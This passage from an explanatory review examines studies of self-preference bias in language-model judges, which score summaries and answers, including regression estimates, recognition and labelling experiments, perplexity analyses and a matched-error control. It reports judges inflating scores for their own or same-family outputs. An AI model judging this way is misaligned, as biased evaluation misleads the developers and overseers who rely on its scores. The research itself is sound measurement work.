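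The other two terms measure bias. $\mathbf{1}_{\text{own}}$ is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is how much higher the judge scores its own text than another model's text with the same human score. $\lambda_F$ is the corresponding increase for text by other models in the judge's family. In the researchers' example, the slope is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25. If people give two texts 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's text and 0.65 to its own.

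This is close to asking what a judge does when people see no difference in quality. The regression doesn't need many pairs with exactly equal ratings, because it uses all the texts to estimate what the judge would do if the ratings were equal. That estimate relies on the assumption that judge scores rise in a straight line with human scores, but the researchers' conclusions stayed the same when they allowed a curved relationship.

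Nine models wrote 5,364 texts in response to 596 prompts. Two hundred of the prompts asked for summaries, half from XSUM and half from CNN/DailyMail, and the rest were mostly general questions and instructions. Three trained raters scored each text on six criteria, including faithfulness, completeness and helpfulness. The same nine models then acted as judges.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own text a bonus. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

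Llama's negative bonus was largest for faithfulness. Human raters saw hardly any difference between models on that criterion, but the Llama judges gave lower scores than the raters did, especially to their own texts. So a model can also be biased against its own text when people see almost no difference.

The bonuses were small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare their size to a difference of 0.02 between two models' average scores, which a reader would hardly notice in a single summary. But most averages were between 0.90 and 1, so 0.02 could still change the order of two strong models.

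Most models also showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions, so the overall results probably overstate how much those models favour their own summaries. The researchers suggest that the models may have been trained on the older summary datasets, which might have taught them to prefer summaries by people or by another model. They couldn't test this without access to the training data.

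Some of the measured bonus may also come from noise in the human ratings. The raters' average agreement (alpha) was 0.28, which gives the mean of three ratings a reliability of about 0.54. When $q$ is noisy, the regression corrects for only part of a real difference in quality and attributes the rest to authorship. If the judge's own texts are truly better by $\Delta$, the human scores have reliability $r$, and $\beta$ is the slope that perfect human scores would give, the estimated bonus is approximately

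$$\hat{\gamma} \approx \gamma + \beta(1-r)\Delta$$

With a slope of 0.8 and a true quality advantage of 0.05, a judge with no self-preference would appear to have a bonus of $0.8 \times 0.46 \times 0.05$, or about 0.018, which is nearly as large as the effects in the study. But 0.05 is a big advantage when most averages fall between 0.90 and 1, so noise is more likely to explain part of the bonus than all of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo is one of the older models in the group, and its answers are unlikely to have been much better than the others', so noise is an even less likely explanation for its bonus.

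Two further checks support the result. The researchers removed the two weakest models, which narrowed the differences in quality. The bonuses shrank slightly, but those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. The researchers then replaced the human scores with average scores from judges outside the family they were testing, and got similar results. However, they used a lenient significance threshold of 10 percent, and their error estimates don't account for how scores for the same text tend to rise and fall together.

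### Newer models on general tasks

All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them newer, on 100 general tasks such as explaining something or writing a short text. The study isn't about summaries, but it concentrates on answers of equal quality.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. They then counted how often a model picked its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. For a baseline, they took equal pairs in which the model had written neither answer, chose one answer in advance, and counted how often the model picked it in both positions.

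| Judge model | Picked its own answer | Picked the target in other pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed no clear bias. Developers therefore can't assume either way whether a newer model will favour itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own text in both of the earlier studies, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the strongest bias against its own answers here. However, the studies' tasks and methods differ too much to conclude that the models themselves changed.

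Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In the baseline pairs, the target is no more likely than its rival to have the style the judge prefers, so a judge that likes long answers would pick the target about as often as one that likes short answers. But if the judge that likes long answers also writes them, it would pick its own more often. The baseline does correct for how often a judge changes its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped.

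The negative results are also ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in both presentation orders in only 19 percent of pairs, but that figure doesn't show how often it picked the rival's answer in both orders and how often its verdict reversed when the order changed.

People had only a small role in deciding which answers were equal. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8 percent of pairs. The researchers chose difficult cases for this check, so agreement may be higher on ordinary pairs. Still, when a model picks its own answer from an "equal" pair, that answer may be one that people would find better.

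### Medical text and current summaries

Medicine would be a good place to test self-preference in summaries, since clinicians can provide expert ratings. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* notes that large medical benchmarks already rank models by judge scores. But much of the medical evidence doesn't measure self-preference in summaries.

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports strong agreement between OpenAI's o3-mini and clinicians on summaries of multiple clinical documents (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge could agree this closely with clinicians and still favour its own text. If it had written only one in ten of the summaries, scoring those moderately too high would hardly affect the overall agreement.

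In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models summarised the Russian-language records of 30 patients, and experts and six judge models rated the summaries. This design could measure self-preference if some models both wrote and judged summaries, but the study's main results are about rating scales and criteria. It found that criteria that work for human raters don't always work for judge models.

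*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* had GPT-4o and four medical professionals rank anonymous answers to clinical cases and questions, including GPT-4o's own. GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly from the professionals' ratings. The paper suggests self-recognition as a possible reason, but general disagreement with clinicians isn't evidence of self-preference. To show self-preference, GPT-4o would have to rank its own answers higher than the clinicians did, and by a wider margin than for other models' answers.

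*CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, uses the same measure as Min and colleagues, subtracting the score other judges give a model from the score it gives itself. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, gave itself 0.882, while other judges gave it 0.786. GPT-4o mini gave itself 0.907, while other judges gave it 0.856. The study describes the first gap as severe bias and the second as moderate, but either gap could also arise if the model was more lenient than the other judges in general.

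In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on medical questions and simulated consultations, but not on summaries. Their physician review was still incomplete, so they compared each judge with other judges. They acknowledge that a model may sometimes prefer its own answer because that answer is clinically better.

The 2026 study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues offers a better comparison for current models judging summaries, because it includes human ratings. GPT-5.4's effect on the judges' average coherence scores implies that it rated its own summaries about 0.73 points higher than the human-written ones. Crowd workers rated GPT-5.4's summaries at most 0.25 points higher.

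Leniency can't explain that difference, because a lenient judge would also score the human-written summaries higher. A general preference for machine text is also unlikely to explain it, since the other four judges rated GPT-5.4's summaries slightly below the human-written ones. But the effect was much smaller for informativeness.

The table compares the main studies of self-preference. The last study used general tasks, and the others used summaries for at least part of their evidence.

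| Study | Judge | Opponent | Human baseline | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Moosavi and Lin | 20 likelihood-based scorers | Summaries by other models | Existing ratings for a few of the models | Mostly favours own model |
| Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-4 | Summaries by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people | 900 judgments, machine summaries only | Favours own, probably more than people do |
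| Min and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B | None: other judges score the same summaries | Not used for this measure | Claude marks own up, Llama marks own down |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Nine models | Text by the other eight | Three raters per text | GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favour own, Llama 3 8B marks own down; mostly weaker for summaries |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Human-written summaries | Crowd workers' ratings | Favours own on coherence, much less on informativeness |
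| Yang and colleagues | 20 models | Other models' answers to general tasks | Small check of which answers were equal | Eight favour own, nine do the opposite, three unclear |

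## Does recognising its own text cause a model to prefer it?

Researchers have proposed three reasons why a judge model might favour its own summaries, and only the first requires it to recognise them. The model may identify a summary as its own and favour it for that reason (*recognition*). It may favour predictable wording whoever wrote it, and find its own wording especially predictable (*familiarity*). Or it may judge by the same criteria it follows when it writes, so its own summaries meet them (*shared standards*). Liu, Iter and colleagues suggested this last cause when GPT-4 scored machine summaries above those of freelance writers.

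If people find two summaries equally good, all three accounts predict that the model will pick its own more than half the time. A high self-preference score therefore can't show which account is right. The accounts differ in what should happen when a researcher changes something about an equal pair:

| Change | Recognition | Familiarity | Shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the author labels | Preference follows the label | No effect | No effect |
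| Reword the model's own summary but keep its facts | Preference fades if the disguise works | Preference fades if the new wording is less predictable | Little effect |
| Use a rival summary that is just as predictable | Model still picks its own | No preference | Depends on content and style |
| Have the judge model reword the rival summary | Preference fades | Preference fades | Preference for its own choice of facts remains |

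Recognition and familiarity can also work together, because a model might identify its own text by how predictable the wording is.

### Can models identify their own summaries?

Panickssery and colleagues showed their three models the pairs of summaries from the preference test and asked each model which summary it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. Its average confidence in the correct answer (the *self-recognition score*, calculated like the self-preference score) was 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.535 and 0.481, and Llama 2 scored 0.514 and 0.505. The paper reports that all three models exceed 50 percent accuracy, but GPT-3.5 fell slightly short of that on CNN/DailyMail.

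All three models were most accurate at telling their own summaries from human-written ones, which may only require telling machine text from human text. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the other two models, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's.

A model could produce much of this pattern without recognising its own text, by labelling the better summary as its own. GPT-4 would then do well because people ranked its summaries highest, and GPT-3.5 would fail to pick out its own summaries when they were paired with GPT-4's. But GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although people liked Llama 2's less, which counts against this explanation.

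When the models were given one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it, GPT-4 almost always answered no. Its average confidence that it was the author did not exceed 0.20 for any source, including GPT-4 itself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered yes for most summaries, even those written by people.

GPT-4 prefers its own CNN/DailyMail summaries more often than its measured recognition can explain. It preferred its own summary regardless of order in 87.7 percent of pairs, but identified it regardless of order in only 59.5 percent. So in at least 28 percent of pairs, GPT-4 consistently preferred a summary that it didn't consistently identify as its own. On XSUM the figures are 59.3 and 53.8 percent, so it may have identified nearly all the summaries it consistently preferred. GPT-4 may respond to signs of authorship that don't affect its answer to a direct question, but then the direct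 question is a poor measure of the recognition that supposedly causes the preference.

### Training a model to recognise its summaries

To test for a causal link, Panickssery and colleagues used *fine-tuning*, or further training on a specific task, to change how well a model recognised its own text, then checked whether its preference changed too. They paired GPT-3.5's summaries of 500 articles with summaries from each of the other sources and trained GPT-3.5 to identify its own by answering "1" or "2". They did the same with Llama 2 and tested both models on 500 other articles. They also tried training on only 2 or 10 examples.

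Fine-tuning could have affected the models in ways that had nothing to do with recognition. As controls, the researchers therefore trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. (They also trained copies to answer "1" every time or at random, which for GPT-3.5 gave scores of 0.5, as expected.) The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5:

| Training | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
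|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, 10 XSUM examples | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.489 | 0.421 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM articles | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Readability, XSUM | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.505 | 0.531 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

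Training GPT-3.5 on XSUM raised its recognition score on that dataset from 0.535 to 0.896 and its preference score from 0.582 to 0.898. The effect also carried over to the other dataset. The two scores form nearly a straight line when plotted against each other. They differ by at most 0.10 in all 34 GPT-3.5 results the paper lists.

The control models, whose training had nothing to do with authorship, show the same relationship between recognition and preference. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, because a link that appeared only after recognition training could be a side effect of that training.

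The same result can also count against recognition as the cause. After GPT-3.5 was trained to pick the longer summary, it mostly picked the rival's on CNN/DailyMail, presumably because its own highlights were usually shorter. It picked the rival's summary in both presentation orders in 75.4 percent of pairs when asked which summary it had written, and in 75.0 percent when asked which it preferred. It apparently kept picking the longer summary whatever the question. All the prompts contain an article, two summaries and a request for "1" or "2", so a model trained on one question may give the same answer to the others. Recognition and preference would then change together without either affecting the other.

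The link within individual pairs has the same weakness. Before any training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its confidence in preferring that summary at 0.41 on XSUM (Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures rank all the examples in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated). The correlation for Llama 2 was higher, at 0.73, even though its recognition was close to chance, so something other than correct recognition must have produced the agreement between its two answers.

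Causation could also run the other way, with a model claiming a text as its own because it prefers it. Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking whether the models preferred summaries from their fine-tuned versions to those from the originals. In the runs where fine-tuning hadn't made the writing worse, the average preference for the new summaries was 0.46. This shows that the models didn't judge the new summaries to be better, but a model could still use its preference to guess who wrote a text.

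### Does the link hold when the questions look different?

One way to check whether GPT-3.5 simply gave its trained answer to every question is to use questions that look less alike. The appendix to the paper contains such results, although the main text doesn't discuss them. The researchers showed the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 one summary at a time and asked either whether it had written it (yes or no) or what grade it deserved from 1 to 5. These are the scores before and after recognition training on 500 articles from the same dataset:

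| Dataset | Rival | Recognition | Preference by grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 0.500 → 0.519 | 0.496 → 0.527 |
| XSUM | Llama 2 | 0.514 → 0.582 | 0.503 → 0.581 |
| XSUM | Claude 2 | 0.505 → 0.597 | 0.499 → 0.598 |
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-4 | 0.493 → 0.721 | 0.492 → 0.494 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama 2 | 0.502 → 0.723 | 0.502 → 0.512 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Claude 2 | 0.498 → 0.806 | 0.499 → 0.538 |

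On XSUM, training on authorship clearly raised the grades that GPT-3.5 gave its own summaries relative to the others. A score of 0.598 means that if GPT-3.5 gave its own summary a 4, it gave Claude 2's about 2.7. A habit of answering "1" or "2" can't easily produce that result, so the grades are better evidence for the recognition hypothesis than the straight line in the paired results.

On CNN/DailyMail, however, GPT-3.5 became much better at telling its highlights from GPT-4's, but its grades hardly changed and it still rated the two almost equally. Grades compress differences, but that can't fully explain this result, because the XSUM grades changed much more after a smaller gain in recognition. So a model can learn to recognise its own summaries without favouring them much more.

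### The irregular Llama 2 results

The paper also claims that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognised their own text with over 90 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 articles. This is roughly right for GPT-3.5, which scored 0.896 and 0.959 on the datasets it had trained on, but Llama 2's corresponding scores were 0.454 and 0.592.

Some of Llama 2's published results contradict each other. After training to answer "1" every time on CNN/DailyMail, it has a recognition score of 0.949 on that dataset, but a separate table shows that its verdict reversed in 97.6 percent of pairs when the summaries were swapped. When a verdict reverses, the model's confidence in its own summary is below 0.5 in one of the two orders, so the pair's score, averaged over both orders, can't be more than 0.75. The average over all pairs therefore can't be much above 0.75. Several of Llama 2's preference scores on CNN/DailyMail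 have the same problem.

GPT-3.5's paired scores and verdicts agree, so this may be an error specific to the Llama 2 results. But it leaves the linear link well documented for only one model. The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4, the only model that clearly favoured its own summaries without fine-tuning.

### Labelling the summaries

Author labels make it possible to change the apparent author of a summary without changing the text. Panickssery and colleagues added the name of a source to each summary, either correctly or with the two names swapped. The table gives the resulting self-preference scores, which always refer to the summary that the model really wrote:

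| Judge model | Dataset | True labels | No labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.73 | 0.705 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.94 | 0.912 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.61 | 0.582 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.46 | 0.431 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 0.82 | 0.511 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.97 | 0.505 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's preference. Its score with no labels is close to its score with true labels, as we would expect if GPT-4 usually identified its summary without help. If labels added to or subtracted from a preference for the text itself, the unlabelled score should be about 0.525, halfway between the scores with true and swapped labels. But GPT-3.5's unlabelled score on XSUM is also closer to its true-label score, although it barely recognised its summaries, so the pattern isn't specific to models that recognise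 their own text.

On CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4 favoured its own summaries most, false labels lowered its score by only about 0.02, so something in the text had more influence than the labels. GPT-4 may have recognised its own summaries despite the labels, but it consistently identified fewer than 60 percent of them without labels. Shared standards, familiarity or a real difference in quality would explain the result more simply.

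Llama 2's results fit none of the three accounts. Adding labels, whether true or false, raised its score from about 0.5 to between 0.82 and 0.97. Given the errors in its other results, this increase is probably weak evidence about self-preference.

The labels also named specific models, so a judge may have responded to a model's reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by telling the judge only that a text was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". They tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

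The study's main experiment used ready-made sentences rather than summaries or other text written by the models. Each model chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences and repeated this 30 times. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection, but a simple classifier still named the right model from its choices 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

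Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. The researchers then adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Among the remaining eight, self-preference averaged 0.003 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The effect varied considerably between judges when the researchers allowed it to, so the average could be near zero because some judges favour their own work and others mark it down.

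The label test matched each judge's own selections with others that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection again with each label. A selection labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than the same selection labelled as another model's. The selection's true source had almost no effect (0.02 points). All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the other label. Six of them both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other, compared with their unlabelled scores.

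Chae and colleagues repeated the label test with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and a different model had then rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12.

These results show that current models treat work differently when a prompt says it is their own. This matters if the judge can see who wrote a text, for example when a model revises a draft that the prompt identifies as its own. The results do not show that models recognise their own unlabelled summaries and favour them for that reason. The researchers also argue that their unlabelled result counts against the familiarity account, since each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar. But that account concerns wording, and every selection used the same ready-made sentences,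 so the design removed most of the familiarity along with the style.

### Do models simply prefer predictable wording?

The usual measure of familiarity is *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. It uses the same token probabilities as likelihood-based scoring, averaged over the length of the text:

$$\text{PPL}(h) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, C)\right)$$

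Here $h$ is a text of $m$ tokens and $C$ is whatever the model read before it. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 5 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. With the probabilities from the earlier example, "A small plane" has a perplexity of about 1.6 and "Two sunbathers died" about 2.3.

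Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the familiarity account on chatbot answers. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared within each group how often people and judge models chose the first answer.

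Most of the judge models chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For four of the six models in this test, the win rates were similar in both sets once the researchers accounted for perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. The models also assigned lower perplexity on average to their own answers than to other models' answers. On this evidence, a model favours its own text because the text is predictable, and authorship adds little.

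GPT-4 showed by far the strongest self-preference in the same study. It chose its own answer in 94.5 percent of the pairs where people preferred that answer, but also in 57.5 percent of those where they preferred the other one. However, the researchers left GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 out of the perplexity test because they couldn't obtain the probabilities. The six remaining models were much weaker, and several had shown little self-preference. The researchers also didn't run an equivalence test on the "similar" win rates, so authorship may still have some effect.

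For summaries, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, provide more direct evidence. GPT-4 graded the summaries in SummEval, and the researchers calculated the average perplexity of the summaries that received each grade. They had to use GPT-3 for this, because GPT-4's probabilities weren't available. These are the figures for coherence:

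| Grader | Summary perplexity, grade 2 | Summary perplexity, grade 5 | Article perplexity, grade 2 | Article perplexity, grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.15 | 5.34 | 8.32 | 6.51 |
| Human experts | 6.80 | 6.36 | 7.67 | 7.63 |

The summaries GPT-4 graded highly were much more predictable than those it graded poorly, while the experts' grades rose only slightly with predictability. GPT-4 also gave higher grades when the article was more predictable. If this were because predictable articles are easier to summarise well, the experts' grades should show the same pattern.

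GPT-4 wrote none of these summaries, so self-recognition can't explain the result. The study leaves open whether GPT-4 would still favour its own summary over an equally predictable one by another author. That is hard to test with the summaries in the main self-preference experiment, because each model wrote its most likely wording at every step. A model would usually find its own summary the more predictable of a pair, so preferring its own text and preferring predictable text would nearly always lead to the same choice.

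### Disguising the author

Panickssery and colleagues suggested rewording a model's text so the model could no longer recognise it, then measuring its preference again. Mahbub and Feng did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), using answers to reading-comprehension questions rather than summaries. Five models read passages of about 4,200 words, chose one of four options and gave a short reason. The same models then judged pairs of these answers in which exactly one was correct. The researchers focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, because choosing it was then clearly a mistake.

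Researchers had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. To check that the replacements hadn't made the answers worse, the researchers collected 2,500 human judgments of 500 answers before and after the change, and people saw no significant difference in quality. The replacements also affected judges much less when they judged other models' answers.

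This fits the recognition and familiarity accounts equally well. Replacing words usually makes a text less predictable, especially for the model that wrote it. Some detectors of machine text rely on this effect, and Mahbub and Feng cite them as the inspiration for their method. A judge that favoured predictable text without recognising its own would therefore also react more strongly to changes in its own answers than to changes in others'.

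Tests on four more models also suggest that recognition isn't the only reason a model prefers its own text. When its own answer was wrong, Mistral Small picked the correct one in 26.8 percent of cases before the replacements and 33.5 percent afterwards, the largest improvement of the four. Yet it had identified its own text only 8.3 percent of the time beforehand, and this fell by just one percentage point.

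In another experiment, each judge model paraphrased the rival's answer in its own style. This should have reduced the influence of style recognition and familiar wording, but the judges identified their original answers more often and preferred their wrong answers more strongly. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles matched, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. This explanation is close to the shared standards account, because a model that misread the passage when answering may misread it the same way when judging.

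They also set style against agreement by combining the option that one model had chosen with a reason that the other had written. The three stronger models tended to accept the rival's correct option when it came with a reason in their own words, while the two weaker ones stuck more to their original option. Style and agreement therefore both mattered, and their relative weight depended on the model. (When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the basic experiment with a control for ordinary mistakes, only one of three judges still favoured its own wrong answers.)

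It is unclear how much of this applies to summaries. A multiple-choice answer commits the model to one option, which the judge may agree or disagree with. A summary has no single right answer, but a model chooses which facts to include and may look for the same facts when it judges. Suppose the model in the beach example rewrote its rival's sentence as "A light aircraft came down on a beach near Lisbon and killed two sunbathers". The sentence would now be in the model's style but still wouldn't mention the emergency landing. If the model still preferred its own summary, the reason would more likely be its standard for which facts matter than the summary's wording.

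### How much of this evidence comes from summaries?

Researchers have also changed a model's internal activations while it judged summaries. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and used three other models to decide which summary was better. They then averaged Llama's activations separately for cases where it wrongly chose its own summary and cases where its choice was unbiased. Adding the difference between the two averages to Llama's activations, a method called *steering*, should push it away from biased choices.

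With no labels on the summaries, steering reversed 97 percent of Llama's unjustified choices of its own summary. But it also reversed 87 percent of the choices where Llama's summary really was better, so it may mostly have pushed Llama towards the other summary. When people checked the cases that the three models had called unjustified, they agreed only 43.8 percent of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate self-preference, let alone show that recognition causes it.

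Researchers have shown that GPT-4 can often identify its own summaries, that recognition training can make GPT-3.5 favour its own, that author labels can reverse GPT-4's preference on XSUM, and that GPT-4 gives predictable summaries higher grades. The evidence that authorship labels affect current models comes from story elements and research proposals, not summaries. The finding that authorship adds little once predictability is equal comes from chatbot answers, and the rewording experiments used reading questions.

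Recognition is probably not the main reason for GPT-4's strong preference on CNN/DailyMail, since GPT-4 often failed to identify the summaries it preferred and false labels hardly affected its choices. On XSUM, recognition remains a serious possibility. The 2026 study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues offers an indirect clue about newer models, because GPT-5.4 favoured its own summaries much more on coherence than on informativeness. If GPT-5.4 favoured them because it recognised them as its own, we might expect a similar advantage on both. A preference for its own way of writing fits the difference better, although the study didn't test for causes.

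None of these experiments measured recognition or perplexity on pairs of summaries that people had found equally good. Panickssery and colleagues had human votes on 200 pairs containing a GPT-4 summary, and GPT-4's answers about authorship for the same kind of pairs. But they didn't report whether GPT-4 favoured the summaries it recognised as its own more than people favoured them.

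## How much of the preference is ordinary judging error?

A judge model that can't tell which of two summaries is better will sometimes pick its own worse one by chance, just as it will sometimes pick another model's worse one, so the choice alone doesn't show self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues raised this objection to most earlier measurements in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

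The objection matters most for studies that count only a judge's mistakes in its own favour. A model's losing summaries tend to come from articles that it found hard. If it misunderstood an article when summarising it, it will probably also misjudge other summaries of that article. For instance, if the model in the beach example took the two victims for passengers, it could write a false summary and then fail to see why a rival's was better. A model might often pick its own summaries of such articles simply because it judges them badly.

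### The matched-error control

To separate the two explanations, the researchers compare how often a judge picks its own losing summary with how often it picks another model's losing summary for the same article. This *matched-error control* has four steps:

1. Find an article for which a trusted verdict says that the judge's own summary is worse than an opponent's.
2. Find another model's summary of that article which also lost to the same opponent.
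3. Have the judge compare each losing summary with the opponent's, in both orders, and record the average probability that it picks the loser.
4. Subtract the probability for the other model's summary from the probability for the judge's own, and average the differences over all articles.

In symbols, let $s(x, A, B)$ be the probability that the judge prefers summary $A$ to summary $B$ of article $x$. With $o_J$ for the judge's own summary, $o_K$ for the other model's and $o_R$ for the opponent's,

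$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big[s(x, o_J, o_R) - s(x, o_K, o_R)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over the $N$ articles on which both $o_J$ and $o_K$ lost to $o_R$.

Suppose a trusted verdict rates "Two sunbathers died when a light aircraft came down on a beach near Lisbon" above two other summaries, perhaps because it names the place. One is the judge's own, "A small plane making an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach killed a man and a girl", and the other is a third model's, "Two people died after a plane landed on a beach in Portugal". The judge picks its own summary over the sunbathers one with a probability of 0.60, and the third model's with a probability of 0.55 (both numbers are invented). Without the third model's summary as a control, the whole 0.60 looks like harmful self-preference. With it, only 0.05 is left, because the judge makes nearly the same mistake about another model's summary.

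If several other models' summaries lost to the same opponent, the researchers average the judge's probabilities for them before subtracting. They then run a one-sided test of whether $T$ is above zero, which can only provide evidence that the judge favours itself.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge losing summaries

The researchers repeated the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges. They kept the original opponents, including the human-written references. The other losing summaries came from newer models: Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B for GPT-4, and three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for GPT-3.5. A third-party judge, GPT-5.2, decided which summaries had lost.

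The results were negative for both judges on both datasets. The fifth column below follows from the two published columns on either side of it:

| Judge | Dataset | Cases | Picked its own losing summary | Picked another model's losing summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |
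| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 114 | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 173 | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 points |

A negative value means the judge picked other models' losing summaries more often than its own. If GPT-4 favoured summaries because it had written them, we would expect a positive value. But a negative value doesn't prove a judge is fair, or that it underrates its own work, because the other models' losing summaries may have been better than its own.

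The samples are small, but the sampling error has an upper limit because a difference between two probabilities can vary only so much. Even at that limit, the 95 percent interval stays below zero in three of the four rows, assuming the cases are independent. For GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail, the interval could run from about −43 to +7 points, so the sign is less certain.

Both judges also preferred other models' summaries that GPT-5.2 had rated worse about two-thirds of the time, which is harder to explain. The researchers attribute most measured self-preference to uncertainty, but a judge that is guessing would pick the worse-rated summary only half the time. The judges may have had different standards from GPT-5.2, or they may have responded to something superficial. Panickssery and colleagues matched their summaries for length and format, but if the newer models' summaries were longer or looked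 different, that alone could have attracted the judges.

### Which summaries really lost?

The results depend on verdicts from GPT-5.2, which comes from the same developer as both judges, and there is some evidence that GPT judges favour models from their own family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this bias in older GPT models. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' requests, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. The paper cautions that its design can't separate family preference from disagreement about quality.

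If GPT-5.2 did favour OpenAI's models, this would lower the control's result, $T$, and could hide real self-preference. Suppose it gives any OpenAI summary a bonus of half a grade. Against Llama 2, GPT-4's summary then loses only if it is worse by more than half a grade, while DeepSeek's loses if it is worse at all. GPT-4's losing summaries would be worse on average than DeepSeek's, so a fair judge would pick DeepSeek's losing summaries more often. The effect is in the same direction against GPT-3.5, because the bonus cancels out for GPT-4, but DeepSeek's summary can lose even when it is slightly better than the opponent's.

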